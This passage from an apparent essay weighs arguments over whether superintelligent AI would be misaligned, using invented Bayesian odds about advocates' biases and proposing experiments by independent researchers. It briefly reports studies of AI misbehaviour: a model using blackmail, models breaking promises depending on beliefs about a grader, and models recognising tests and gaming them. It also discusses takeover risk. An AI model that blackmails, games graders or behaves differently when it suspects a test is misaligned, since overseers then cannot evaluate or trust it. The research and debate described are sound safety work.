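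The experiments have origins too. OpenAI helped run the study of o3, whose findings were awkward for the company. Its partner, Apollo Research, offers evaluations and monitoring for misbehaving AI, so it has some interest in finding misbehaviour. The paper labels its sample transcripts "cherry-picked", so they serve as illustrations, and the percentages are better evidence. The blogger who tested Olmo called the result "bad for my research" and published the code and every output. Anthropic's account of the blackmail needs more caution, because a company would rather blame science fiction than its own methods. Outsiders could check it by training similar models with and without such text.

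### The same discount for both sides

Suppose a reader has weighed everything that they or a specialist can check, and gives odds of 4 to 3, or 57 per cent, that a superintelligence built by present methods would not want what its developers intended. We can call this outcome "danger" and its opposite "safety". The reader has yet to weigh each side's case for the premises that rest on judgement.

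Suppose the reader would find no fault with one attempt at such a case 60 per cent of the time if its side is right and 20 per cent of the time if it is wrong. A case that survives then has a likelihood ratio of 3 if it was the only attempt. Under the earlier formula for an advocate who makes several attempts and shows one that survives, the ratio falls to 1.47 for five attempts and 1.01 for twenty. The reader's final odds of danger are

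(4 ÷ 3) × (ratio for the danger side ÷ ratio for the safety side)

| Attempts by the danger side | Attempts by the safety side | Confidence in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 5 | 57% |
| 5 | 20 | 66% |
| 20 | 5 | 48% |
| 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 20 | 1 | 31% |

If the reader discounts both sides equally, the discounts cancel, and confidence in danger depends only on the checkable premises. If the reader decides that Mechanize's motive is stronger and assumes twenty attempts on that side and five on the other, confidence in danger rises to 66 per cent. The opposite assumption lowers it to 48 per cent. In the last two rows, the reader takes one side's judgement at face value and almost ignores the other's. Two readers who agree about all the checkable evidence can end up at 80 and 31 per cent just because they disagree about who is biased.

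The discounts cancel exactly only because the reader found the two cases equally convincing. Suppose the reader is better at spotting bad arguments for danger, and would miss the flaws in only 10 per cent of them. Confidence in danger would then be 73 per cent with one attempt on each side, 69 per cent with five and 60 per cent with twenty. Equal discounts can therefore change the answer, but large ones bring the reader's confidence back towards the level that the checkable evidence supports.

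All these inputs are invented, and the number of attempts is the hardest to defend. We can't infer from a large salary or a valuable company how many arguments someone tried. Yudkowsky has had more than two decades to find persuasive ways to make his case. Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay more recently, but could draw on objections that other people had already made in public. Anyone who wants to use the 66 or the 48 per cent has to explain why one side tried four times as many arguments.

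New evidence can matter as much as the most lopsided assumption in the table. If an experimental result were three times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, it would raise the reader's probability of danger from 57 to 80 per cent, regardless of which side had the stronger motive.

### Evidence that would make the origins irrelevant

The most useful next step would be for people with no stake in either argument to repeat the promise-breaking experiment on fully safety-trained models from several companies. If beliefs about the grader made little difference to the finished models, and this stayed true as companies trained them for longer, the argument from control would be much stronger. If the gap kept growing despite the safety training, the argument from evolution would be stronger.

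Researchers could also test whether an AI's aims are predictable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If researchers used measurements like these to forecast how a new model would behave in situations unlike its training, and were usually right, it would be hard to maintain that an AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict. Repeated failures would support Yudkowsky and Soares, particularly if the models behaved in ways no one had proposed.

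Developers could test whether lessons carry over by writing down the methods that fixed one generation of models and applying them unchanged to a much stronger one. A separate team that didn't know what the developers had fixed would then look for faults. If the methods kept working over several large jumps in ability, readers would no longer have to trust Barnett and colleagues that repeated improvement can continue.

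Models can spoil tests like these by recognising them. Højmark and colleagues give examples of a model reading a stated grader preference, deciding that it was a trap and siding with the user or with OpenAI's leadership instead. They trained models to hold false beliefs partly to avoid this problem. But even a model that never suspects a test hasn't had a real chance to take over. The claim that there will be only one try will therefore probably keep depending on judgement for longer than any other premise on either side.
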